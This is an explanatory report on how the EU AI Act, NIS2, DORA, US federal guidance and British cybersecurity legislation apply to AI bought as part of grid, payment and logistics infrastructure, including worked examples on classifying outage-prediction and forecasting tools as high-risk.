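# Which Safety Rules Apply When AI Is Bought as Grid, Payments or Logistics Infrastructure

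## How AI enters power grids, payment systems and logistics

Power companies, payment firms and logistics operators use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast demand, detect faults and fraud, plan routes and steer machines. They usually buy it as part of a larger product or service, such as control-room software, card processing or a fleet of warehouse robots, and the rules that apply depend largely on that product or service and on the firm that runs it. A few of these rules exist because of AI, chiefly the European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI adopted in 2024. Legislators and regulators wrote most of the others to address other dangers, such as cyberattacks, blackouts, bank failures and machines that injure people.

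Much also depends on whether the software monitors or controls physical equipment. Engineers call hardware and software that does this operational technology, as opposed to office computing. Grid companies and ports run a great deal of it, while payment firms run almost none. A payment firm's AI instead does harm by blocking good payments or letting bad ones through.

### What each industry buys

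An electricity grid has to keep supply and demand in balance from second to second because it stores very little electricity. Operators therefore forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms hours and days ahead, then schedule power stations to match, which is called dispatch. Machine learning (software that learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer) suits forecasting well because there are years of demand and weather records to learn from, and each day's outcome shows how good the forecast was. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the grid operator for most of Texas, describes more accurate forecasts as one benefit and decision support as another. Decision-support software gives control-room staff real-time recommendations when they have to respond quickly to a change in demand or generation.

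AI is also used in the equipment itself. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) sorts these uses by layer, from the sensors at the bottom of an industrial site to the business network at the top. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this guidance with eight other agencies from the US and six allied countries. Some modern local controllers run small, pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance load or hold the equipment in a known safe state. One layer up, models analyze data from supervisory control systems and alert operators to early signs of trouble. Site-wide systems use models to predict when a machine will need maintenance. Large language models, which work with text, are mostly used in the business layers, where they may handle data that the operator has exported from the plant. The list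 includes both established and potential uses, so it is a better guide to where AI can be used than to how widely it is used now.

In payments, the best-known use is fraud scoring. A model takes the amount, the merchant, the device and the customer's past behaviour and returns a score within a fraction of a second. If the score is above thresholds set by the firm, the firm blocks the payment or asks the customer for more proof. Transaction screening looks for other things, such as names on sanctions lists and patterns that suggest money laundering. *AI and the future of payment system oversight*, a commentary by three payments advisers published by OMFIF, a think tank that works with central banks, also lists customer onboarding and liquidity management, which means having enough money in the right place to settle on time. It raises the concern that operators are converging on a small number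 of vendors and models, so that one flaw could hit many institutions at once, but gives no figures for this.

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of firms were already using AI, up from 58% in 2022, and that a further 10% planned to within three years. The 75% figure is getting old, but the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* still relies on it while the two regulators work on a new survey. The figure covers finance as a whole, so the rate among payment firms could be higher or lower.

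Logistics firms buy routing software, which assigns loads to vehicles and puts the stops in order, and forecasting software, which estimates how much stock or labour a site will need. They also buy warehouse robots and autonomous vehicles. Fleet software directs each robot around the warehouse, while the robot's own sensors keep it from running into people and shelves. The vehicles range from tractors that shuttle containers around a port to driverless trucks on public roads.

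It is hard to say how common these uses are in logistics. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) is a concept note for guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) plans to write for infrastructure operators. It includes autonomous robots and vehicles among its examples, and lists redundant safety systems and fail-safe controllers as the features that would make them trustworthy. In the note, NIST also asks industry to submit its current and emerging uses of AI. Since NIST was still collecting examples in April 2026, the public record outside finance is probably thin.

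### What the AI is allowed to do

The same model can be nearly harmless or quite dangerous depending on how its output is used. Four roles cover most cases, and many of the rules depend on which role the model has.

| Role | What people do | Power grid | Payments | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | Decide what to do, if anything | Alert that a transformer is overheating | Fraud score on an analyst's screen | Forecast of tomorrow's parcel volume |
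| Recommends | Accept or reject a specific proposal | Suggested change to power station output | Proposal to hold a payment | Proposed route for a driver |
| Acts within limits | Set the bounds and take over outside them | Controller that balances load between fixed thresholds | Automatic refusal above a set score, with staff on the doubtful cases | Warehouse robot with a separate fail-safe controller |
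| Acts alone | Review results afterwards, if at all | Security agent that cuts off a suspect device unprompted | Approval or refusal with no human review | Truck with nobody on board or on call |

CISA and its partners divide AI more coarsely into passive and active systems. Operators can put a passive system's recommendations through their existing procedure for approving equipment changes. An active system influences control directly, so a problem can escalate before anyone in the control room notices it. The agencies advise against letting AI control equipment without a person in the loop.

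Fully autonomous AI was rare in British finance at the time of the 2024 survey. Despite its headline, The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reports that only one use in 50 involved fully autonomous decisions. Another 55% involved some automated decision-making. About a quarter of those were semi-autonomous, which is close to acting within limits, because the model makes a range of decisions itself and people handle the critical or ambiguous ones. In the remaining uses, more than two-fifths of the total, the AI presumably only provided information or recommendations. Most of the models were used in areas where a mistake would have a small effect.

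These categories are less distinct than a table suggests. A payment firm can turn a model that flags transactions into one that refuses them by changing a setting, without changing the model. Habit can also gradually turn recommendations into decisions. An operator who has seconds to respond, and whose software has been right the last 500 times, will probably accept the next recommendation too, which makes the human decision mostly a formality. CISA warns that staff who over-rely on AI can miss safety-critical information because the AI missed it, and can lose the skill of running equipment by hand. Even a forecast, which only informs, feeds into the next day's schedule for power stations. If it is badly wrong for the evening peak, the operator starts the evening short of power.

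### How it arrives

Sometimes the buyer sets out to buy AI. In a worked example from CISA, a company wants a predictive maintenance system for an industrial generator. It writes down the goal (detect likely failures 30 days ahead), the measures of success (25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs) and the safety and security requirements, including a low rate of false alarms. Everyone involved knows the system uses AI, so someone can ask a lawyer about it before the company signs.

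AI can also arrive through an update. A vendor adds a model to a control system that the operator may have owned for ten years, and a new panel appears on the screen. The agencies report that equipment vendors increasingly build AI into their devices, for instance to predict changes in grid frequency. The agencies expect more devices with AI that can change how equipment is controlled as well as monitor it.

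AI can also come as a cloud service. The operator sends out data and gets back scores or forecasts, and the vendor can replace the model remotely. Some devices with built-in AI need an internet connection to work, so a company buying hardware may also come to depend on a remote service without realizing it. A third of the AI uses in the Bank of England survey came from third parties. Tech Monitor, reporting on the same survey, gives 56% for operations and IT and 64% for risk and compliance, which probably includes much of the fraud and sanctions work. The three largest outside suppliers accounted for 73% of the cloud services that firms reported and 44% of the AI models, which gives some support to the OMFIF advisers' worry about concentration.

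Finally, a vendor's tool may contain a general-purpose model, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. A large language model, for example, might summarise alarm logs for a control room or draft a report on a suspicious payment. The operator has a contract with the tool's vendor, and the vendor has one with the model's developer, but the operator and the developer may never have dealt with each other. Foundation models, a near-synonym for general-purpose models, made up 17% of AI uses in the Bank of England survey. These routes can also combine, as when an update adds a language model to a cloud-based fraud-detection service.

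A company can go through all this without entering anything in a register of AI systems, partly because "AI" has no settled definition. Engineers have long forecast load with ordinary statistics, and a vendor that replaces the old formula with a neural network may keep selling the forecast under the same product name. CISA and its partners acknowledge that definitions vary between jurisdictions, and their own account of AI techniques includes ladder logic, the simple programming that has run industrial controllers for decades. Depending on the definition, a company's AI inventory might list only a chatbot or much of the equipment in a plant.

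The other reason is organisational. Purchasing departments review purchases, which usually don't include updates. A depot manager who orders a self-driving forklift thinks of it as a forklift rather than an AI system. The agencies note that vendors' lack of openness can also hide functions that make outside connections or change engineering workflows. They advise operators to inventory their AI components and negotiate contracts that require vendors to describe AI features in detail, which suggests that operators don't generally know what AI they have.

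### Three families of rules

AI-specific rules apply to a system because it is AI, but its purpose usually determines whether their serious duties apply. The AI Act applies most of its safety duties to high-risk AI systems, which it defines through a closed set of categories. For infrastructure, the most important category is safety components, which are parts that perform a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The same model could be high-risk at one grid company and not at another, depending on what each company uses it for.

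Sector rules, including those for critical infrastructure, apply whether or not AI is involved. Which rules apply usually depends on the operator's status. A firm that runs high-voltage lines in North America has to meet the NERC CIP standards, the mandatory cybersecurity rules for the bulk power system, and a European bank has to comply with DORA, the EU regulation on the digital resilience of financial firms. For robots and trucks, the rules often depend on the type of product instead. Coverage can be patchy, and according to the recitals of the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive, existing energy and transport laws deal with only certain aspects of operators' resilience. The directive was the EU's attempt at an overarching framework for all hazards, natural or man-made.

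Procurement rules depend on the buyer, what is being bought, and the price. Public bodies and many utilities must follow tendering law, while a private payment firm relies mostly on the contract terms it negotiated.

Suppose a company that runs local power lines in a European region receives a routine update to its control-room software, and the update adds a machine-learning load forecast. Cybersecurity duties cover the forecast from the first day because they cover the company. Whether the AI Act's main duties apply depends on what the forecast is for, which someone must notice the forecast to check. The company signed the software contract years ago, so tendering law may not apply unless the change is big enough to count as a new contract.

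The cybersecurity duties in that example come from NIS2, the EU's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), which covers 18 sectors. It applies to organisations of the types listed in its two annexes that are at least medium-sized, meaning roughly 50 staff, or turnover and a balance sheet above €10 million. Some organisations are covered whatever their size, such as the only provider of an essential service in its country, or a firm that a member state has formally identified as a critical entity under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. The annexes list electricity producers, suppliers and grid operators, as well as banks, railways, ports, shipping companies, and postal and courier services. They do not name payment institutions, road hauliers or warehouse operators, although DORA covers payment institutions, and a haulier that also delivers parcels might count as a courier.

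Larger firms in the more critical sectors are "essential" entities, and most other covered firms are "important" entities, which face lighter supervision. Both must manage cybersecurity risk, including risk from suppliers and in the systems they acquire, and report significant incidents. The directive's minimum list of ten security measures does not mention AI, but the duties cover any device that processes digital data automatically under a program, including those that run AI forecasts. The directive also covers cloud providers and data centres, so the company that hosts the AI may have its own duties. Where another EU law sets equivalent requirements for a sector, as DORA does for finance, that law applies instead.

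The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive as regards simplification measures* (2026) would amend NIS2. According to the National Law Review, it would set clear rules for electricity producers with more than 1 MW of capacity and treat small mid-cap firms, those just above medium size, as important entities. A more immediate difficulty is that NIS2 is a directive, so it applies to companies through national law, which countries had to pass by October 2024. On 8 July 2026 the Commission announced that it was taking Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to implement NIS2, according to The News International's *EU takes Ireland, Spain, France and Netherlands to court over cybersecurity rules* (2026). A grid operator in one of those countries could therefore have fit the directive's description without yet being bound by a national law implementing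 it.

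## How the EU AI Act decides which infrastructure AI is high-risk

The AI Act is a regulation, so unlike NIS2 it binds companies directly. High-risk status brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. A system can become high-risk through EU product law, when the AI is part of something like a lift or a vehicle. It can also qualify through Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For software that runs a grid or a road network, the relevant entry is usually point 2 of Annex III.

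Point 2 covers AI that its provider intends as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The entry is only one sentence long, so companies have to work out for themselves whether a particular tool fits it. The most detailed help is in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, expects market surveillance authorities to start from the Commission's reading, so a company that departs from it will need to document its reasons.

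Businesses had until 23 July to suggest changes to the draft guidelines, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), a law firm's briefing. Secure Privacy reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. As of early December, it does not appear to have done so.

Since the draft came out, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has amended the definition of a safety component and postponed the high-risk duties. The draft includes the new dates but quotes the old definition, so the Commission will have to revise at least that part.

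### Working through the test

A company first has to determine whether the software is AI. Under the Act, an AI system infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A neural network that forecasts load does this. Ladder logic that only runs rules an engineer wrote almost certainly does not, although CISA's broader description of AI includes it.

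The next question is what the system is for, which the provider defines in its instructions, technical documentation and sales materials. This gives the provider some room to avoid the rules through careful wording, which the European Commission tries to limit. If a provider presents a tool as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the tool's purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the sales brochure shows the tool protecting a substation. This could matter a great deal for control-room assistants built on general-purpose models, which vendors often advertise as suitable for any task.

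The system also has to serve one of the listed sectors. The European Commission reads electricity supply broadly, including generation, transmission, distribution, storage, power exchanges and companies that pay customers to shift their demand. It excludes hydrogen, and it does not read the gas entry as covering oil. Safety components in nuclear energy production are also outside point 2, because separate treaties and laws cover nuclear safety. AI in the ordinary electrical parts of a nuclear plant could still fall under point 2.

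According to the Commission, infrastructure AI is high-risk only if the operator using it is a critical entity under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. Member states had until 17 July 2026 to identify these operators. An operator qualifies if it provides an essential service, has its infrastructure in the country, and an incident there would significantly disrupt the service. Member states consider factors such as the number of users, the operator's market share and the area an outage would affect, and must review their lists at least every four years.

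The Act does not clearly contain this condition. It borrows the directive's definition of critical infrastructure, which covers any asset, network or system necessary for an essential service, whether or not the state has identified the operator. The Commission's reading gives operators certainty, because they know whether their government has identified them. But it also means that the same fault-detection software, protecting the same kind of transformer, could be high-risk at one company and not at a smaller one.

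This reading also makes classification difficult for vendors, who have to classify a product before they sell it, even though a customer's status as a critical entity may be confidential. The European Commission says that vendors can choose to meet the high-risk requirements for all customers, and that critical entities can demand compliance in their tender documents without saying why. A vendor could presumably avoid the duties by stating that its product is not for critical entities, but it would then lose some of its largest customers.

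### What counts as a safety component

Most of the difficulty is in Article 3(14)'s definition of a safety component. A component meets the definition if it performs a safety function, which since July 2026 has meant that its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property. It also qualifies if its failure or malfunction endangers people or property, whatever the provider built it to do.

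In its chapter on regulated products, the European Commission treats AI as a safety component if its failure could create a more than theoretical danger, even if the AI has no safety function. Failure includes missed detections, false alarms, slow responses and gradual loss of accuracy. The Commission gives the example of AI that tunes combustion in a household gas appliance to save energy, which is not a safety function. The AI is still a safety component if the appliance's design means that a malfunction could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide.

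The European Commission is much stricter in its chapter on critical infrastructure. There, AI is a safety component "only if" it performs one of six safety functions:

- monitoring for situations that could directly lead to physical harm, such as abnormal behaviour in the infrastructure
- detecting a need for maintenance or inspection, such as a worn part, where neglect could directly endanger the infrastructure and people
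- preventing harm, for instance by stopping equipment from starting when something looks wrong
- controlling or limiting harm by adjusting how the infrastructure operates
- reducing the consequences of harm, for instance by triggering a safe stop
- controlling or supervising another system that performs a safety function

Nearly all of these require a direct connection to the physical integrity of the infrastructure. The Commission therefore excludes AI that only informs, supports, organises or optimises. It also excludes components designed solely to prevent non-physical harm or damage caused by third parties.

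Pure cybersecurity tools are also excluded, such as decoy systems that lure attackers or software that looks for intruders on a grid company's network. The European Commission is following recital 55 of the Act (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before the articles of an EU law). NIS2 already deals with the risk that a cyberattack could black out a city. The exclusion applies only to critical infrastructure. In the products chapter, the Commission accepts that a cybersecurity component can be a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property.

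When classifying an AI system, a company should also consider whether a backup system directly protects the infrastructure and could prevent the harm. The Commission treats this as a factor to weigh, but does not specify how reliable the backup has to be, how often it should be tested, or whether it still counts if it reads the same faulty sensor as the AI. The classification of software can therefore depend on equipment that its vendor did not supply and may never have seen.

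### The filter

Even if a system meets all the conditions above, the provider can exempt it under Article 6(3), which the European Commission calls the filter. The exemption covers systems that only perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, look for patterns or deviations in past decisions without replacing human judgment, or do preparatory work for someone else's assessment. The filter never applies to AI that profiles individuals. Vendors also cannot avoid the rules by splitting a product into modules that each seem harmless, because the Commission assesses modules together if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose.

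The four tasks are drawn from work with case files and decisions about people, and they are hard to apply to a substation. A tool that files inspection reports by site could probably use the filter, but one that recommends a particular switching action probably couldn't, because the Commission thinks a specific recommendation plays a decisive role in the decision.

A provider that uses the filter has to document its assessment, show it to national authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendment shortened the registration form but kept these duties. A provider that decides its tool is not a safety component doesn't need the filter, so the duties don't apply to it. The Commission's narrow definition of a safety component excludes most grid software, so authorities will have no list of the excluded tools if they later want to check whether vendors classified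 them correctly.

### Payments and most of logistics

Point 2 does not mention payments. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive covers banking and financial market infrastructure, so a government can identify a bank as a critical entity, but the AI Act's list omits both sectors. The closest entry is critical digital infrastructure, which includes cloud providers and data centres. As a result, a fire-alarm controller that uses AI in a cloud provider's data centre can be high-risk, even though the AI running on the servers there to decide which payments go through is not.

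Point 5(b) of Annex III is the entry closest to payment firms' own software. It classifies AI as high-risk if its purpose is to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons (individuals, as opposed to companies) or give them a credit score, with an exception for AI that detects financial fraud. The exception applies only to this entry, although people sometimes describe it as a general exemption for fraud detection. A typical card-fraud model would fall outside point 5(b) anyway, because it estimates whether a payment is genuine, not whether the customer can repay a loan. The exception matters more for borderline cases, such as a lender's model that checks loan applications for forged payslips. If the lender also used that model's score to set interest rates or credit limits, the exception would not cover that use.

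Screening for money laundering mostly falls outside the list as well. Annex III's law enforcement entry covers private firms that act on behalf of the authorities. The European Commission gives the example of an accounting firm that uses AI to detect money laundering because the law requires it to. The firm is acting on its own behalf, so its system is not high-risk under that entry. The same reasoning should apply to a payment firm.

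In logistics, point 2 covers only road traffic. The Commission takes this to mean the people who manage roads, so the user has to be a road authority or an operator of intelligent transport systems, such as networked traffic signals. A haulier does not qualify because it does not manage roads. Railways, shipping, ports, airports, parcel networks and warehouses are not on the list, although the resilience directive covers several of them. A port company would not normally be a road traffic entity, even though one of the Commission's examples is AI that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges and quaysides.

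Some logistics AI can be high-risk for other reasons. Robots and vehicles may qualify through product law. Software can fall under the employment entry, which is meant to protect workers rather than keep goods moving, if it assigns warehouse tasks based on workers' behaviour or personal traits, or if it monitors their performance.

The omissions have some logic because point 2 is about physical danger. The European Commission does not count purely financial loss or minor disruption as endangerment, even under the failure limb. A model that wrongly blocks wages for 50,000 people would cause hardship, but it would not directly injure anyone or damage a building. Legislators left that kind of failure to financial regulation.

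### The Commission's examples

The European Commission gives examples for every sector in point 2. Those in the middle column are high-risk only if the user is a critical entity.

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Cameras, radar and drone control that protect a site's perimeter; anomaly detection that supports decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Demand forecasts; outage warnings; imbalance forecasts; anomaly analysis to improve later operation; cybersecurity monitoring; checks on meter installation |
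| Gas | No example | Predictive maintenance for pipelines |
| Heating | No example | Patrol robots in heating plants |
| Water | Pressure sensors; prediction of sewage overflows that affect drinking water | No example |
| Road traffic | Control of traffic lights; detection of heavy objects on weak bridges; links between water levels and locks; live translation for transport staff | Analysis of traffic flow; predictive maintenance |
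| Digital infrastructure | Fire-alarm control in cloud computing centres | Handling of trouble tickets; prediction of network load |

In these examples, the Commission puts demand forecasting outside point 2 because other systems handle the core safety functions. On this reading, the local power company in the previous section has no high-risk duties for the load forecast that its software update added, whether or not its government has identified the company as a critical entity.

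Other examples are harder to reconcile. Anomaly detection is high-risk when it helps grid staff decide on load distribution, stability or shutdown. An outage-warning tool also detects anomalies, and it alerts the control room so that staff can switch load before the power fails. The Commission says the warning tool is not high-risk because it is one precaution among several, is not essential to safe operation, and would not cause an outage by raising a false alarm. Those could be good reasons in a particular control room, but nothing in the two descriptions shows that they apply to the warning tool and not to the anomaly detector. The Commission also considers only false alarms, although a missed outage is more worrying, especially if staff have come to rely on the tool.

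The Commission's treatment of predictive maintenance has a similar problem. Detecting worn parts is one of the six safety functions, yet the Commission excludes both of its infrastructure examples. It excludes the pipeline tool because the tool does not directly control safety functions and separate safety systems keep working without it, which is a sensible use of the backup principle. But it excludes the road tool partly because the road system can function without it. That standard would leave hardly any safety components, because Recital 55 describes them as things that infrastructure does *not* need in order to function. The Commission makes the same point about its bridge detector, which it compares to an emergency button.

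The Commission excludes the patrol robots because they can detect problems but not intervene, even though monitoring and detection is the first function on its list. Yet it includes perimeter cameras, which also mostly detect things. Their inclusion is surprising because they guard chiefly against intruders, and the Commission had just excluded components designed solely to prevent damage by third parties. The live translation tool is another surprising inclusion, since it only passes on information.

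The oddest example is the imbalance forecast, which predicts whether supply and demand will match over intervals such as 15 minutes. The Commission accepts that a faulty forecast could mislead the grid operator and market participants, affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply. But it excludes the forecast from the high-risk category because it sees no direct link between the system and the potential harm.

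Human involvement is another difficulty. The Commission states that it does not affect whether a system falls within Annex III, and that a provider cannot make a system low-risk just by adding a person to the process. Under the filter, human involvement can help show that the AI's task is only preparatory. Yet the Commission excludes the outage-warning tool partly because it does not act by itself and only gives the control room more options. The Commission could reply that it excludes the tool because the tool has no safety function, and that it mentions the human role only as background. I find that hard to reconcile with the anomaly detector, which is high-risk even though it also leaves the decision to staff.

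### Whether the narrow reading fits the law

There is a good case for reading point 2 narrowly. Almost any software in a control room could contribute to an outage if it went wrong, so a broad reading might make most of a grid company's software high-risk. In the 2026 amendment, the European Union cited this kind of overreach as a reason to change the definition, which it said should include only AI that could harm people or property. Recital 55 also describes infrastructure safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property.

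Existing safeguards also matter, because grids have protective equipment that disconnects a line when the current is too high, whatever the forecasting software predicted. Adding a warning tool to a control room that had none usually makes a company safer, even if the tool misses some outages, and heavy duties could discourage the company from buying one.

The failure limb is still in the law, but the Commission's "only if" list consists entirely of safety functions, leaving no room for AI that has another purpose and is dangerous when it fails. The European Union could have deleted that limb in July but reinforced it instead. A new Article 6(1a) excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of matters such as performance optimisation, convenience and quality control. Under Article 6(1b), AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component despite this exclusion. Neither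 paragraph makes an exception for critical infrastructure or requires the danger to be direct.

The Commission also focuses on the physical integrity of the infrastructure, which is a poor measure of danger in a power grid. A blackout can kill someone who depends on a ventilator at home without damaging a single cable or transformer. Recital 55 gives large-scale risks to life and health as the reason for including infrastructure. The European Commission's general web page, *AI Act*, similarly describes infrastructure safety components by what their failure could do to people.

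The narrow reading is therefore easiest to defend for tools whose failure leaves the operator no worse off than before. It is weakest for the imbalance forecast, because the Commission describes how an error there could spread to the grid. A court could still exclude that forecast if it found that the chain of events was too long or that operators had enough time to correct the error. But those findings would depend on the facts of each grid, while the draft excludes the whole category.

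### An outage tool that changes over time

Suppose a distribution company that is a critical entity buys a tool to predict outages. At first the tool sends warnings to the control room, and staff decide whether to switch load to another line. This is almost exactly the Commission's example, so the tool is not high-risk under the draft. The answer is less certain under the failure limb, where it would depend on whether staff still watch the grid as carefully as they did before.

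A year later, the vendor releases an update that lets the tool switch load by itself. Most of the Commission's reasons for the exclusion no longer apply, because a false alarm could now lead the tool to overload a healthy line or cut off customers. If part of the tool's purpose is to protect equipment or people, it probably performs the fourth function on the list, limiting harm by adjusting how the infrastructure operates. The vendor could argue that the tool is still not high-risk because the company has an older, independent system that disconnects overloaded lines. That argument is weaker under the failure limb, because the older system cannot stop the AI from cutting power to a hospital, even though it can stop a line from burning out.

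Finally, the company retires the old system to save money. Only the AI now protects equipment from overload damage, so it should be high-risk on either reading.

Duties under the Act depend on who made each change. The vendor released the switching update, so it has to reassess its product. If the company had connected the warning tool to its switches itself, it could have taken on the provider's duties. Article 25 of the Act, as summarised in the European Commission's general principles, places those duties on anyone who changes an AI system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. Under the European Union's 2026 amendment, the original vendor would then have to help with documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one.

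Retiring the backup is harder to classify because the AI itself has not changed. If the vendor's instructions required an independent backup, the company is now using the tool outside its intended purpose and may have become its provider. If the instructions did not mention backups, it is unclear whether anyone has to classify the tool again, so this change could be the easiest of the three to miss, even though it is the most dangerous.

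### When the duties begin, and what happens to older systems

The amendment moved the start date of the high-risk duties for Annex III systems, including infrastructure AI, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, it moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Union blamed the delay partly on late technical standards and on member states that had not yet set up their authorities.

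Sources differ on when the amendment passed. According to the Official Journal, the European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June. The two institutions signed the regulation on 8 July, and it came into force on 27 July, three days after publication. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, instead gives 29 May as the adoption date. It also reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management.

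If a high-risk system was on the market or in service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk requirements apply only if its design changes significantly after that date. According to the recitals, the relevant date is when the first unit of a given type and model went on sale. A vendor that lawfully sells one copy of a grid-protection tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design for years without meeting the requirements.

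This could matter a lot in infrastructure, where companies often keep control systems for decades. If the company bought the outage tool in 2026 and the switching update arrived in 2028, the update would probably be a significant design change, and the duties would apply if the tool was then high-risk. If the update instead arrived in early 2027 and the company retired its backup in 2029, the AI's design would not have changed since the deadline, so the tool could stay exempt even though it had become the last safeguard.

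The deadline is stricter for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. Their providers and deployers have to comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. This should cover traffic-control AI at a road authority, but it is less clear whether it covers AI at a state-owned grid company run as an ordinary business.

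## What applies in the United States and Britain, which have no general AI law

Neither the United States nor Britain has a statute that sorts AI systems by risk, so a power company in Texas or Yorkshire that buys the same outage tool does not have to work out whether it is a safety component. The company's existing regulators decide which of their rules apply, and they usually treat the AI as something they already regulate, such as software, a statistical model or a piece of equipment. Driverless vehicles are the main exception, because both countries have laws written for them.

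What a company has to check depends on how regulators classify the product, which they can do without deciding whether it counts as AI. Cybersecurity rules for the grid treat a load forecast as software and cover who can access it and what damage an attacker could do. A bank supervisor treats a fraud score as a model that someone other than its developers should test. A workplace safety inspector treats a warehouse robot as a machine that might crush someone.

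This is easier for vendors, who don't have to classify a product before they know who will use it. The weakness is that AI can fail in ways the older category doesn't cover. A load forecast can lose accuracy because customers have bought heat pumps and electric cars, even though nobody has changed the software or attacked it. A rule about intrusions wouldn't cover that problem, but a required check of the model would probably find it. So a bank's fraud score may get more scrutiny of its accuracy than a grid company's forecast, simply because the two industries' regulators started with different worries.

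### Britain's rulebooks and the new cyber bill

British regulators have said their rulebooks are broad enough to cover AI for now, according to the law firm Linklaters (2026) in its outlook on payments regulation. For a payment firm, the relevant rules include the Consumer Duty (which requires firms to aim for good outcomes for retail customers), the operational resilience regime and payment services regulation. The Financial Conduct Authority has opened a review of AI's long-term effects on retail finance, so its position could change.

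Ministers have taken a similar position. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records Baroness Lloyd of Effra's February answer to a parliamentary question, in which she said that a range of existing rules apply to AI. Her examples were data protection, competition, equality and online safety law, none of which is about keeping the electricity on. Britain relies on the energy regulator, Ofgem, and on cybersecurity regulations for that. Ofgem seems to handle AI and cybersecurity together, since its witness in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Second sitting)* was its director for both.

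In a debate published by Westminster Brief, a minister explained that the bill in that title would extend the cybersecurity regulations to data centres above a certain size, medium and large providers of outsourced IT services, and "large load controllers", which manage big flows of electricity to and from smart appliances. A load controller's AI would come under the rules because of the electricity the company controls, whatever software it uses.

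The bill is not yet law. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the Lords are due to return to the bill on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Companies will probably have to wait some time after it passes for the detailed duties. ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026), a compliance website, expects little practical effect until around 2028, because the government must first consult on and write secondary legislation.

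The government has changed its mind about whether the bill should mention AI. In February 2026, a minister urged an MP to withdraw amendments on AI risks, arguing that the bill was "technology-agnostic" and that naming AI would give one source of risk undue priority (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, transcript of the committee debate). By 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was looking for ways to strengthen the bill against AI cyber risks and loss of control. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) mentioned reporting near misses and reducing AI-driven risk across organisations.

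A week later the government tabled an AI amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its aim as a modest one, to help the government understand AI cyber incidents and prevent repeats. Smith's opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) describes broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise them if they refuse. In Smith's reading, the bill could cover an AI developer as a critical supplier if an energy company uses its model.

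Smith opposes the clause, partly for fear that it will delay British access to new models, and so has some reason to read it broadly. But the two accounts are compatible, because ministers can ask for a broad power while describing a modest use for it. If the clause becomes law, the secondary legislation will matter more than either description. The powers Smith describes apply to developers, so they would not by themselves govern how a grid company chooses or supervises its AI.

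Britain's approach depends heavily on how well regulators enforce existing rules. During the bill's committee stage, an MP told regulators that some in industry were worried about low levels of incident reporting and enforcement under the current cybersecurity regulations. In November the House of Lords' National Resilience Committee concluded that the bill falls short on security standards (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). The committee wanted ministers to widen the scope of regulation and give regulators enough resources to enforce it.

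### Federal guidance in the United States

Most of what the US federal government has written about AI in infrastructure is guidance. CISA's principles for operational technology are advisory, and NIST is preparing guidance of its own. According to NIST's *Concept Note*, it will be a "profile", a version of the agency's general AI Risk Management Framework adapted to critical infrastructure. NIST intends it to point operators to specific practices and help them explain their requirements to developers and suppliers.

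A power company can ignore NIST's profile unless a regulator, a contract or another law gives it legal effect, because NIST does not inspect power companies. Federal agencies have binding rules for the AI they buy, but these don't apply to private utilities.

Bills in Congress that sound relevant may not affect operators either. The AI Fraud Accountability Act, listed in August in a law firm's tracker (Steptoe, 2026), would ban the use of AI to impersonate people with intent to defraud. It targets fraudsters and would not require payment firms to improve their own fraud-detection models.

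### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Montana has an AI-specific duty for infrastructure, but it is part of a law that legislators wrote mainly to limit regulation. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) lets state and local government restrict the lawful use of computing only when doing so is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. The governor signed it on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025), and it took effect immediately.

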